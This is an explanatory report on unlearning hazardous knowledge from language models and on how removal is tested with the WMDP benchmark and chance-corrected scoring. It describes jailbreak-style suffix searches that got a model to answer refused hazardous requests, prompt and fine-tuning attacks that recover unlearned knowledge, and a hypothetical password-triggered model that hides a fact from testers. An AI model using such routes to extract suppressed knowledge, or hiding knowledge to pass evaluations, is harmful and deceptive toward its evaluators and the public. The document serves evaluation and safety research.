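# Testing whether hazardous knowledge has been removed from an AI model or is only being guessed

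## How hazardous knowledge is removed from a model and how removal is tested

Large language models learn from text on almost every subject, including a small amount that bears on making biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. Some developers try to remove this knowledge from a model, or keep the model from learning it, and then test whether it is absent. The usual test is multiple choice with four options per question, so blind guessing would score about 25%, the chance level. Suppose a model scored 64% before the removal and 35% afterwards. On a test of 1,273 questions, 35% is about 446 correct answers, compared with about 318 from blind guessing. Testers then have to work out whether the model still has any of the hazardous knowledge.

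The score alone can't show whether the hazardous knowledge remains. The extra correct answers might come from facts still stored in the model, clues in the questions, general science that nobody tried to remove, or the way the tester ran the test. Researchers have several ways to tell these explanations apart, developed mostly on models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Understanding that work requires knowing what removal does to a model and how the standard test is scored.

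### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. For a language model, a mistake is a bad prediction of the next piece of text. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. Nobody enters facts one at a time, so there is no list of facts to delete from. What the model has learned about chess openings, for example, is spread across weights that it also uses for other things.

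Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, for instance to make it better at reading radiological images. It costs far less than pretraining, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

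### Refusal, unlearning and data filtering

Chess openings can serve as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants a model to give no help with chess openings has three quite different options.

The most common safeguard is to fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, such as questions about the Sicilian Defence in chess. This leaves the knowledge in the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed how easy this protection can be to bypass. Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, refused two hazardous requests when they asked directly. They then used an automated search to find extra words to append to each request, and the model answered both in fewer than 50 steps of the search.

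Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge. The main difficulty in testing is that the model's answers alone don't reveal which of these has happened. When Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search against Yi-34B after unlearning, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This is a real difference from refusal, but the evidence comes from two requests and one kind of attack, and a model that gives no answer under one attack may still hold the answer.

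In data filtering, the developer removes the chosen material, here every text on chess openings, before training the model, so the model never learns from it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs do some basic filtering for safety. Sorting the text is hard because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which developers either leave in some dangerous text or throw out text that the model needs for other things. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

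A recent case shows how hard the results of removal can be to interpret. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on K3, an earlier model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts lowered the score, but most of the ability remained. It may have come from text the filter missed, from what K3 had already learned, or from general programming skill, and these three figures aren't enough to tell which.

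### The main families of unlearning methods

Every method starts with two bodies of text: a forget set, which covers the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which covers knowledge the model should keep. In the chess example, the forget set might be opening manuals and the retain set a general encyclopedia.

The first family of methods raises the loss on the forget set. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the text easier to predict. Gradient ascent, which *UNO* (2025) presents as the simplest approach, adjusts them in the opposite direction. Nothing in the procedure confines the damage to chess openings. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, a collapse of knowledge the model should have kept, even when the developer alternates it with ordinary training on the retain set.

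Methods in the second family disturb the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes a particular text. The best-known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with their benchmark. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term is the average squared distance between the model's activations on forget-set text and a large, fixed random vector. Minimizing it makes the early layers produce large, meaningless activations on such text, which the later layers can't process. The second term is the average squared distance between the new and original models' activations on retain-set text, and minimizing it keeps everything else as it was. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Since RMU changes only three layers, its inventors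 acknowledged that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

A third family of methods trains the model on wrong answers. The developer pairs questions about the forget set with false or random responses and fine-tunes the model to produce them, hoping they will displace the right ones. LLMU, an earlier method that Li and colleagues adapted for comparison, includes this kind of training. It did badly on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on hazardous biology fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. This is weak evidence about training on wrong answers alone, because it comes from one adaptation of a method that also uses other techniques.

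Some newer methods act during pretraining and fall between unlearning and filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* reserves some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject and sets them to zero after training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the training data and also raises the loss on the unwanted subject at intervals throughout pretraining. Medical knowledge, the harmless test case, was then harder to restore by fine-tuning than after filtering alone.

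To judge these methods, researchers compare up to three models. The original model is the one before unlearning, and the unlearned model is the one after it. The never-trained model has the same design but learned without the forget set, so it gives the best available evidence of how a model behaves when the knowledge is really absent. It is expensive to produce because researchers have to repeat the pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for models of 6.9 billion parameters. Most work on hazardous knowledge starts instead from an off-the-shelf model. *ICCU* (2026) explains that ordinary pretraining data already covers much of the hazardous material, so researchers can apply unlearning to such a model directly. They then have an original and an unlearned model, but often no never-trained model to show how a model without the knowledge would score.

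### The WMDP benchmark

Most of this research tests removal with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. A consortium of academics and technical consultants built it for more than $200,000, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI among the leading participants. Before it appeared in 2024, governments and AI companies kept their tests for hazardous knowledge private, and outside researchers had no common way to measure removal.

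The questions and answers in a public test of dangerous knowledge could themselves be dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore left out hazardous knowledge and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, which is why the test is called a "proxy". At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two further experts decided whether each question revealed anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

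The result is 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers normally report the domains separately. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they doubted that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

There is one direct check of whether the proxy questions stand in for truly hazardous ones. WMDP's builders had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they tested Zephyr-7B on these before and after applying RMU. Both times, the model's accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that results on the public subject matter carry over to the more sensitive material. It can't rule out a fault in the multiple-choice format, which both sets would share, and later researchers did find that models can answer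 some WMDP questions without the hazardous knowledge.

To score the model, the tester's program shows it a question, the four options with their letters, and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The program looks only at the probabilities for A, B, C and D and records the highest as the model's choice. Because the model doesn't write anything, it can't decline or say that it doesn't know. Even a model that would produce gibberish in conversation gets a letter for every question and should score near 25%. Other set-ups allow refusals. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment for a coding model, reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions.

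The table below shows the percentage of questions that the three models Li and colleagues treated with RMU answered correctly before and after unlearning. Each model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. The last column shows results on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
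| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These are large drops with little apparent loss of general ability, and they made RMU the leading method. But every score after unlearning is still above 25%, and Mixtral's 34% in biology nearly matches the example at the start of this section. The general average also hides larger losses in some subjects. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance level, even though the subject includes plenty of harmless medicine.

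The models in the table are now old, but the benchmark is still in use, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses Zephyr-7B for its WMDP experiments. The four much larger open-weight models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions without any unlearning, so they have much more hazardous knowledge to remove, and results on Zephyr-7B may not carry over to them.

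WMDP measures only factual knowledge. Its builders say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Removal research relies on the first claim, which assumes that a low score reflects missing knowledge, but this assumption is in doubt after unlearning.

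### What depends on the verdict

How much it matters that a model retains hidden knowledge depends on who will hold the weights. A company that keeps them on its own machines can filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, so knowledge that never shows in an answer is a fairly contained problem. Li and colleagues intended RMU for this setting, and they reported that fine-tuning on the forget set brought the cybersecurity knowledge back.

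An open-weight release removes all of those controls, because anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall the copies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. They conclude that the capability scores that trigger extra precautions before a release should be lower for open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that a worst-case assessment has to consider the model after malicious fine-tuning. Before an open release, it is therefore very important to know whether a model that scores 35% lacks the facts or has them but fails to show them.

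A developer can also make the opposite mistake and take lucky or well-informed guesses for stored knowledge. The developer may then keep removing material and erase more of the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, or may hold back a model that outside researchers could have used and inspected. Much of the knowledge is dual-use, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders need it as much as attackers do. Li and colleagues suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted users such as security professionals. This works only while the developer keeps control of the original's weights.

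## What a correct answer can mean: stored, suppressed, guessed or worked out

A model may answer a question correctly after losing the relevant fact, or wrongly while still storing it. A WMDP score is therefore not a direct measure of forgetting, though papers on unlearning often treat it as one. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, describes the score as reflecting "whether the model has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge".

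### One question, four explanations

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a harmless example, the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Suppose a developer has tried to remove this fact from a model, and the model still answers 1948.

The simplest explanation is retention, meaning the founding year is still in the weights. In the plainest case, the model gives the year as it did before, and would probably still do so if the tester reworded the question or left out the two options.

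In suppression, the model retains the knowledge, but a change stops it from appearing in answers. The model might say 1949, produce gibberish or waver between the two years. It may also answer 1948 now and then, since the change may work for some wordings and not for others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers the hypothesis that unlearning adds an inhibitor that acts only in certain contexts and is shared by all the removed facts, so training the model on a few of them disables it for the rest. Suppression may also come with some real loss of knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places a middle grade between suppression and true forgetting, in which the knowledge is weaker and an attacker may recover only part of it.

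The model may instead have lost the founding year and be making an informed guess. It still retains the facts that the United Nations dates from 1945 and that several of its agencies followed within a few years. These facts make the earlier year slightly more likely, so the model picks 1948. Over many questions of this kind, it would do better than chance, but it would give the wrong year for any agency founded late.

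The last explanation is reconstruction, in which the model works out the removed fact from knowledge that the developer left in place. For example, a model that knows the WHO celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2023 can calculate that it was founded in 1948. This answer is as reliable as a stored one, and the developer can prevent it only by also removing the anniversary and every other fact that reveals the year. Reconstruction differs from informed guessing only in how completely the remaining knowledge determines the answer. The same problem arises with hazardous subjects when a model can derive an answer from ordinary science.

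A model that gives the correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one hasn't necessarily retained the knowledge. If it guesses from context or does the subtraction, it will favour 1948 without having stored it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states a common assumption in the field, that a model lacking a piece of knowledge should in theory give the correct and incorrect answers almost the same probability, but this holds only if the model guesses blindly.

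Reading the model's explanations helps a little. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked at WMDP answers that unlearned models got right after an attempt to recover the knowledge. Only 40–47% of these answers appeared genuine, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text, so the correct letter was weak evidence of usable knowledge. The other answers weren't necessarily guesses, because unlearning can also damage a model's ability to explain knowledge it still has.

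### Measuring information about an answer

Deeb and Roger wanted a definition of removal that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Their idea can be illustrated with a set of imaginary worlds, half where the WHO was founded in 1948 and half where it was founded in 1949. In each world, a developer trains a model and then applies unlearning. If the unlearning has worked, nobody can tell from a model's weights which year the WHO was founded in its world. The weights will still vary because training involves chance, but the variation won't depend on the founding year.

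In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, θ is the model's weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning process. The process fully removes the information about the question if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in units called bits. For a question with two possible answers, one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the entropy is

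H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain. Mutual information is the entropy before learning something minus the average entropy afterwards.

If somebody answers the WHO question by flipping a coin, the odds are still 50:50 after you hear the answer, so it carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A well-calibrated predictor that is 90% confident in its answers is right nine times out of ten. Its answer leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy, so it carries about 0.53 bits. A score of 90% therefore corresponds to only a little more than half of the available information.

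Scores can also mislead when one kind of answer is correct more often than the other. If the earlier year is correct in 70% of a set of two-year questions, a model that always picks the earlier year will score 70%. It would give the same answer whichever year was correct, so its answers carry no information about any particular organisation. The table below compares this model with others, each answering a set in which the earlier and later years are correct equally often.

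| How the model answers | Score | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always picks the earlier year, which is correct 70% of the time | 70% | 0 bits |
| Is right 70% of the time, whichever year is correct | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Is right 90% of the time, whichever year is correct | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Is always right | 100% | 1 bit |
| Is always wrong | 0% | 1 bit |

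A very low score, as in the last row, can be a sign of retention. If a model always picks the wrong one of two options, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and get every question right. This matters for methods that train a model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger tried one that trains on every incorrect option of each question, so in principle the correct option can be recognised as the one missing from the training data.

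The definition also concerns the weights, which can hold much more information than a model's answers reveal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument about the internal states a model computes while it processes a question. The last part of the network turns those states into words, and if it doesn't use the sensitive fact, the output may reveal very little about that fact. The information in the states depends on the earlier layers, so changing only the last part doesn't reduce it. The argument applies most clearly to methods that leave the earlier layers alone. RMU changes some of them, so the argument doesn't establish how much information RMU leaves behind.

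*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a fact as unlearned when the model is about as unsure of the answer as a model trained without that fact. It contrasts this with obfuscation, which adds false alternatives and leaves the original fact in place. One obfuscating method led Llama-3.1-8B to give New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian. The paper's own method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options in multiple-choice questions about a person. The model then declined to answer about 93% of open-ended questions about the people it was meant to forget. This behaviour is useful, but it is weaker evidence of removal, because training for even probabilities will tend to produce them whether or not the fact has left the weights.

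In practice, nobody can retrain a large model on data from a world where the WHO was founded in 1949. Deeb and Roger therefore estimated the mutual information indirectly, by training the unlearned model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and testing it on the rest. High accuracy on the rest means the information was still in the model. Accuracy near chance makes its absence likely but doesn't prove it, because a different method might still recover the facts.

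Such tests work only if they don't supply the answers themselves. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an earlier attack in which a computer-optimised prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on WMDP biology. They estimated that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits and that the prompt could hold about 1,500. The answers would therefore fit, but the attackers had tuned the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the rest.

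Feng and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.2-1B is better evidence. They trained a copy of the model until it had memorised the biology test, then tuned a prompt on that copy. When they gave the prompt to the ordinary model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of the improvement may still come from the ordinary model's own knowledge, since nobody had applied unlearning to it and the prompt may simply have helped it answer in the right format.

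### Why the definition covers only facts that nobody could guess

Zero mutual information is a very strict standard. Deeb and Roger point out that anyone who knows what the WHO is also knows that it wasn't founded a million years ago. A model with a basic grasp of modern history therefore has some information about the founding date, and a developer could remove all of that information only by removing the history as well. Nobody wants this, so Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as a choice between two neighbouring years. For their test sets, they also require that nobody could realistically guess a removed fact from the other removed facts and the rest of the training data.

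By that standard, even the WHO question is doubtful, because the training data of a recent model probably mentions the anniversary. A model can also guess answers about invented facts. TOFU, a widely used test, consists of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some of these questions and tested it on others they had held back. Its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 couldn't have stored anything about the fictitious authors beforehand, so the questions must share patterns that let a model guess.

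The restriction leaves out facts that other facts imply. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France. Should it also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? There is no mathematical answer, so someone has to choose how far the removal should reach, and two developers could reasonably choose differently. Scientific knowledge is full of such connections, so the facts that best suit the definition are rather unlike the subjects developers want to remove.

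Deeb and Roger's approach also doesn't cover skills such as coding, because it is hard to divide programming into parts that share little information. They had to filter WMDP before using it, since some of its questions test skills and others rely on the same pieces of information. In a post on the research, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger suggested that the approach could extend to most skills. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, for instance, and a developer could remove that knowledge in much the same way as any other fact. A commenter replied that models seem to use different internal circuits for memorised facts and for skills, so unlearning may work differently on the two. This seems to me a fair caution against generalising, since Deeb and Roger's results concern facts.

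Yoon and colleagues describe how a test of facts can miss a skill. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and then has to undo the training. The model might refuse every question from that collection and still be better at mathematics than it would have been without that training.

### Removing a document and removing what it taught

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate names for two goals that are both called unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, as when a person asks a company to delete their data. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, and the examples in the forget set only illustrate what should be removed.

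Let D be the training data and S the forget set. Perfect untraining gives a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without S. Perfect unlearning gives a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without S_full, which contains every example of the concept in D.

Suppose the forget set is a single encyclopedia article about the WHO. Thousands of other texts also give the founding year, so a model trained without the article would still answer 1948. Perfect untraining would leave the model almost unchanged, and a correct answer afterwards would not indicate failure. To unlearn the founding year perfectly, the model would also have to lose what it learned about it from all the other texts.

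A model may still be able to depict something when particular material about it is missing from the training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data for CommonCanvas, an image generator, contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw something that resembles him, because the data included people's own photographs of the character.

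Yoon and colleagues make much the same distinction but use the terms the other way round. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of data, and they classify what WMDP measures as the suppression of a capability. A claim that a method "achieves unlearning" can therefore mean nearly opposite things in two papers from the same year. The model used for comparison shows which meaning applies. For hazardous knowledge, the relevant comparison is with a model that was never trained on the subject, because a model trained without only the documents in the forget set may still contain a great deal of knowledge about it.

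This ideal often can't be met. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers who start from an off-the-shelf model don't know which texts taught it what, and that the forget set may never have been in its training data. The proposed definition also doesn't cover some abilities, because they come from so many different examples that S_full has no natural boundary.

The distinction also determines what membership inference can show. Membership inference tests check whether a particular document was in a model's training data, often by measuring whether the model predicts its text unusually well. If the test can no longer detect the WHO article, that is evidence of successful untraining, but the model may still know the founding year from other sources. Deeb and Roger had already rejected membership inference for this reason in 2024, since someone trying to misuse a model doesn't care which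 document a fact came from.

According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), unlearning can leave traces, such as stock refusals or extremely bad predictions on the removed text, that reveal the text was in the forget set. An outsider could then use a membership test to identify the document even if the model could no longer supply any of its contents.

### Whether removal asks for too much

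Some of the same researchers accept that safety may not require removal. On this view, a suppressed fact that nobody can extract is no more dangerous than an absent one. Deeb and Roger write that it may be enough to make the information hard to access. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing answers is often enough when the goal is only to control what users see. Bogen and colleagues add that removal also has limits, because a user can put the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

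It is hard to show that nobody can extract hazardous knowledge from a model. Even if a tester tries a hundred attacks and they all fail, someone else's attack may succeed. The unlearning method RMU held up well against many automated attacks, but people then got past it with prompts they wrote themselves. Deeb and Roger conclude that direct tests tend to overestimate a model's resistance to extraction, and that removing the knowledge is probably the safer target, even though safety doesn't strictly require it.

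*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* by Dingeto (2026) draws the line between hidden and erased knowledge in a different place. Knowledge counts as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out, and as erased if none of these can, even if further training could restore it. Dingeto's method reads a model's internal states to see which of the options it recognises as correct. Across eight models told to hide their answers, the method identified the right option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, the figure was 28–40%, where chance was 25%. After unlearning with RMU and another method, recognition fell to about the level of the unknown questions.

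Dingeto therefore places RMU on the side of erasure, while Deeb and Roger found that most of the information was still in the weights. These results are compatible because internal states show what a model activates in response to a question, and the weights may hold facts that the question no longer activates. Deeb and Roger had made this point about similar readings of RMU models, which revealed little even though attackers could still get answers out. Those attacks used only prompts, so they also cast doubt on whether RMU meets Dingeto's own standard for erasure.

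Roger argues that further training is a better test than prompting because it favours the attacker. Developers can patch prompts one at a time, which makes a thorough attack laborious, whereas even a modest effort at retraining tends to recover a lot of knowledge. But this advantage could disappear if developers learned to make models that resist retraining. Roger imagines a model that appears to have forgotten a hazardous fact unless the prompt contains a secret password. If retraining couldn't recover the fact, testers would conclude that it was gone, even though anyone with the password could still retrieve it.

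## Correcting a multiple-choice score for chance

Papers on unlearning often treat a WMDP score near 25% as the sign of success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* that a successfully unlearned model should score about as well as random guessing. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) also uses 25% as the reference for its biology test.

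A model that knows nothing about a subject should score at about the chance level. Testers want to infer the reverse, that a model scoring at about chance knows nothing about the subject, but this requires further assumptions. One is that every question depends on knowledge the developer tried to remove.

WMDP doesn't fully meet this condition. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 of the cybersecurity questions, which found that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. The model in that work, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept this accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and fell to chance on the other 108, its score would be

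(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

Perfect unlearning would then give a score of about 30%, or 37% if the model got all 20 harmless questions right. The paper's own method scored 37%, so on the most favourable reading, its unlearning was perfect and the model answered every harmless question correctly.

The 25% criterion also assumes that a model learned the answers from texts like those in WMDP's forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched that set for keywords from the correct answers. It found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method could therefore erase everything in the cybersecurity texts and still leave the model scoring well above 25%.

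### The correction for guessing

When multiple-choice tests became common, critics complained that pupils could gain marks by luck, so testers introduced a formula that subtracts the marks expected from guessing. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains that the formula assumes a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or guesses at random among all the options.

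Suppose each question has k options, and a test-taker gets R questions right and W wrong. A blind guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right. With four options, three wrong answers therefore point to one lucky right answer, and in general the number of lucky answers is about W/(k − 1). Subtracting these leaves the number of answers the test-taker knew:

corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

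If the test-taker answers every question, dividing by the number of questions gives the same result as a share:

corrected share = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After unlearning, the model at the start of this report got 446 of 1,273 questions right and 827 wrong. Under the formula, about 276 of the right answers count as luck, which leaves 170, or 13% of the test. The same correction lowers the model's score before unlearning from 64% to 52%. The model appears to have kept more than half of its ability when judged by raw scores (35 out of 64), but about a quarter when judged by corrected scores (13 out of 52).

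The correction makes a score easier to interpret, but it adds no evidence. Frary points out that if nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected score is just the raw score rescaled, and it ranks everyone in the same order. This applies to the standard WMDP procedure, which takes a letter from the model for every question. Frary also considers "correction for guessing" a misleading name, because the corrected score does not estimate what somebody would score if guessing were impossible.

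### Partial knowledge

The correction's weak point is its assumption that test-takers either know the answer or guess blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". Test-takers can often rule out some of the options without knowing which of the others is right.

A model that can always rule out two of the four options but doesn't know any of the answers will guess between the remaining two and score 50%. The formula converts this to (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 33%, which would mean that the model knows a third of the answers.

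Much weaker partial knowledge would explain the scores models get after unlearning. A model that rules out just one wrong option per question scores 33%. One that rules out two wrong options on 40% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest scores 35%. So does a model that has the knowledge to answer about 13% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The last two models pose different risks but have the same score, both before and after correcting for chance. Ruling out an option may not require knowledge of the subject, since the wording of a question can reveal that an option is wrong.

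Mistaken beliefs, by contrast, lower the score. Frary mentions test-takers who do worse than if they had guessed because they are convinced that a wrong option is right. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers, always falls for a wrong option on another 30% of the questions, and guesses blindly on the remaining 60%. It scores 10% + 15% = 25%, which the formula corrects to zero, as if the model knew nothing. This could easily happen with unlearning methods that train a model on wrong answers.

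*Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, an early review from the American Educational Testing Service, lists partial knowledge among several factors that weaken the formula's mathematical basis. Another is a preference for options in certain positions, which matters a great deal for language models.

### A separate guessing rate for each question

Item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use, drops the idea that every question is equally easy to guess. It describes each question by a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The version for multiple-choice questions is the three-parameter logistic model, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits to work by Birnbaum in 1968. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) uses it in a national assessment of school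 pupils, and NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* (2008) gives the formula:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a test-taker with very low ability picks the right option. The probability is close to c when θ is far below b, because the fraction is then close to zero, and it approaches 1 when θ is far above b.

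The classical correction in effect sets c to 1/k for every question, whereas the three-parameter model estimates c for each question from people's answers. In the 2019 reading assessment, NCES's estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. Very weak readers would get the question with the highest estimate right almost half the time. On the question with the lowest estimate, they would do much worse than blind guessing among four options, presumably because a wrong option looked attractive.

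If the average c on a test of hazardous knowledge were 0.33 instead of 0.25, a score of 35% would be only two percentage points above the floor, and the corrected share would fall from 13% to about 3%.

Researchers have begun to apply this model to AI systems, but they treat the guessing parameter, c, in different ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fixes c at one divided by the number of options, as the classical formula does. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates c for each question and takes it to cover any success that doesn't depend on knowledge. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns against reading c as literal guessing, because with language models it may also reflect a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt or memorised questions. On most of the benchmarks in that paper,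 including c did not clearly improve the results.

A high c therefore shows that weak models often get a question right, but not why. Estimating c also requires answers from many models, including some weak ones, and an unlearned model may not behave like an ordinary weak one. If researchers have a never-trained model, its score is a more direct replacement for the 25%.

### How far luck can move a score

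Even a model that guesses blindly on every question will rarely score exactly 25%. The typical size of the deviation is the standard error,

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the expected score and n is the number of questions. About 95% of blind guessers will score within 1.96 standard errors of 25%. For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273), or about 1.2 points, so the margin is about 2.4 points. The table shows the margin for the three WMDP domains and for the smaller sets of 157 questions on which Deeb and Roger tested whether removed facts had come back.

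| Test | Questions | Margin (points) | Range for blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±1.9 | 23.1–26.9% |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | ±2.4 | 22.6–27.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | ±4.2 | 20.8–29.2% |
| One of Deeb and Roger's sets | 157 | ±6.8 | 18.2–31.8% |

Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology questions after RMU. Blind guessing is very unlikely to produce that score on 1,273 questions, but it could on 157. Deeb and Roger averaged the results of two runs, which narrows the margin of error to about 4.8 points if the runs tested different questions. Correcting a score for guessing widens the margin by a third, because the formula divides by 0.75. On 157 questions, the corrected score is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so a model that retained 5% of the answers would usually be indistinguishable from one that retained none.

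### Why a score at chance does not prove ignorance

The clearest counterexample comes from Liu and colleagues, who state the 25% criterion in the same paper. Their method leaves the model unchanged. A separate program checks each prompt and, if it concerns a forbidden subject, corrupts the numbers that represent its words before the model processes them. With this filter, Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 64.2% to 24.7%, and the score of DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion parameters, fell from 76.5% to 23.2%. Neither model's MMLU score fell.

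Both results meet the criterion, but every fact is still in the weights, and anyone who ran the model without the filter would get the original score. The low scores are also partly by design, because the procedure for choosing the strength of the corruption can target a random guesser's score. Liu and colleagues are open about this, and they designed the method for users who have no access to the weights.

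A model may also fail to express its knowledge because unlearning has damaged the way it answers. The standard four-option test can't show how often a model would decline to answer, so *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time. This rose to 62.5% after RMU and 94.2% after negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more controlled relative of gradient ascent. The NPO model also often produced gibberish when it had to write an answer. *Leak@k* takes these results as evidence that NPO removes the knowledge, but a model that has learned to avoid the subject would behave the same way.

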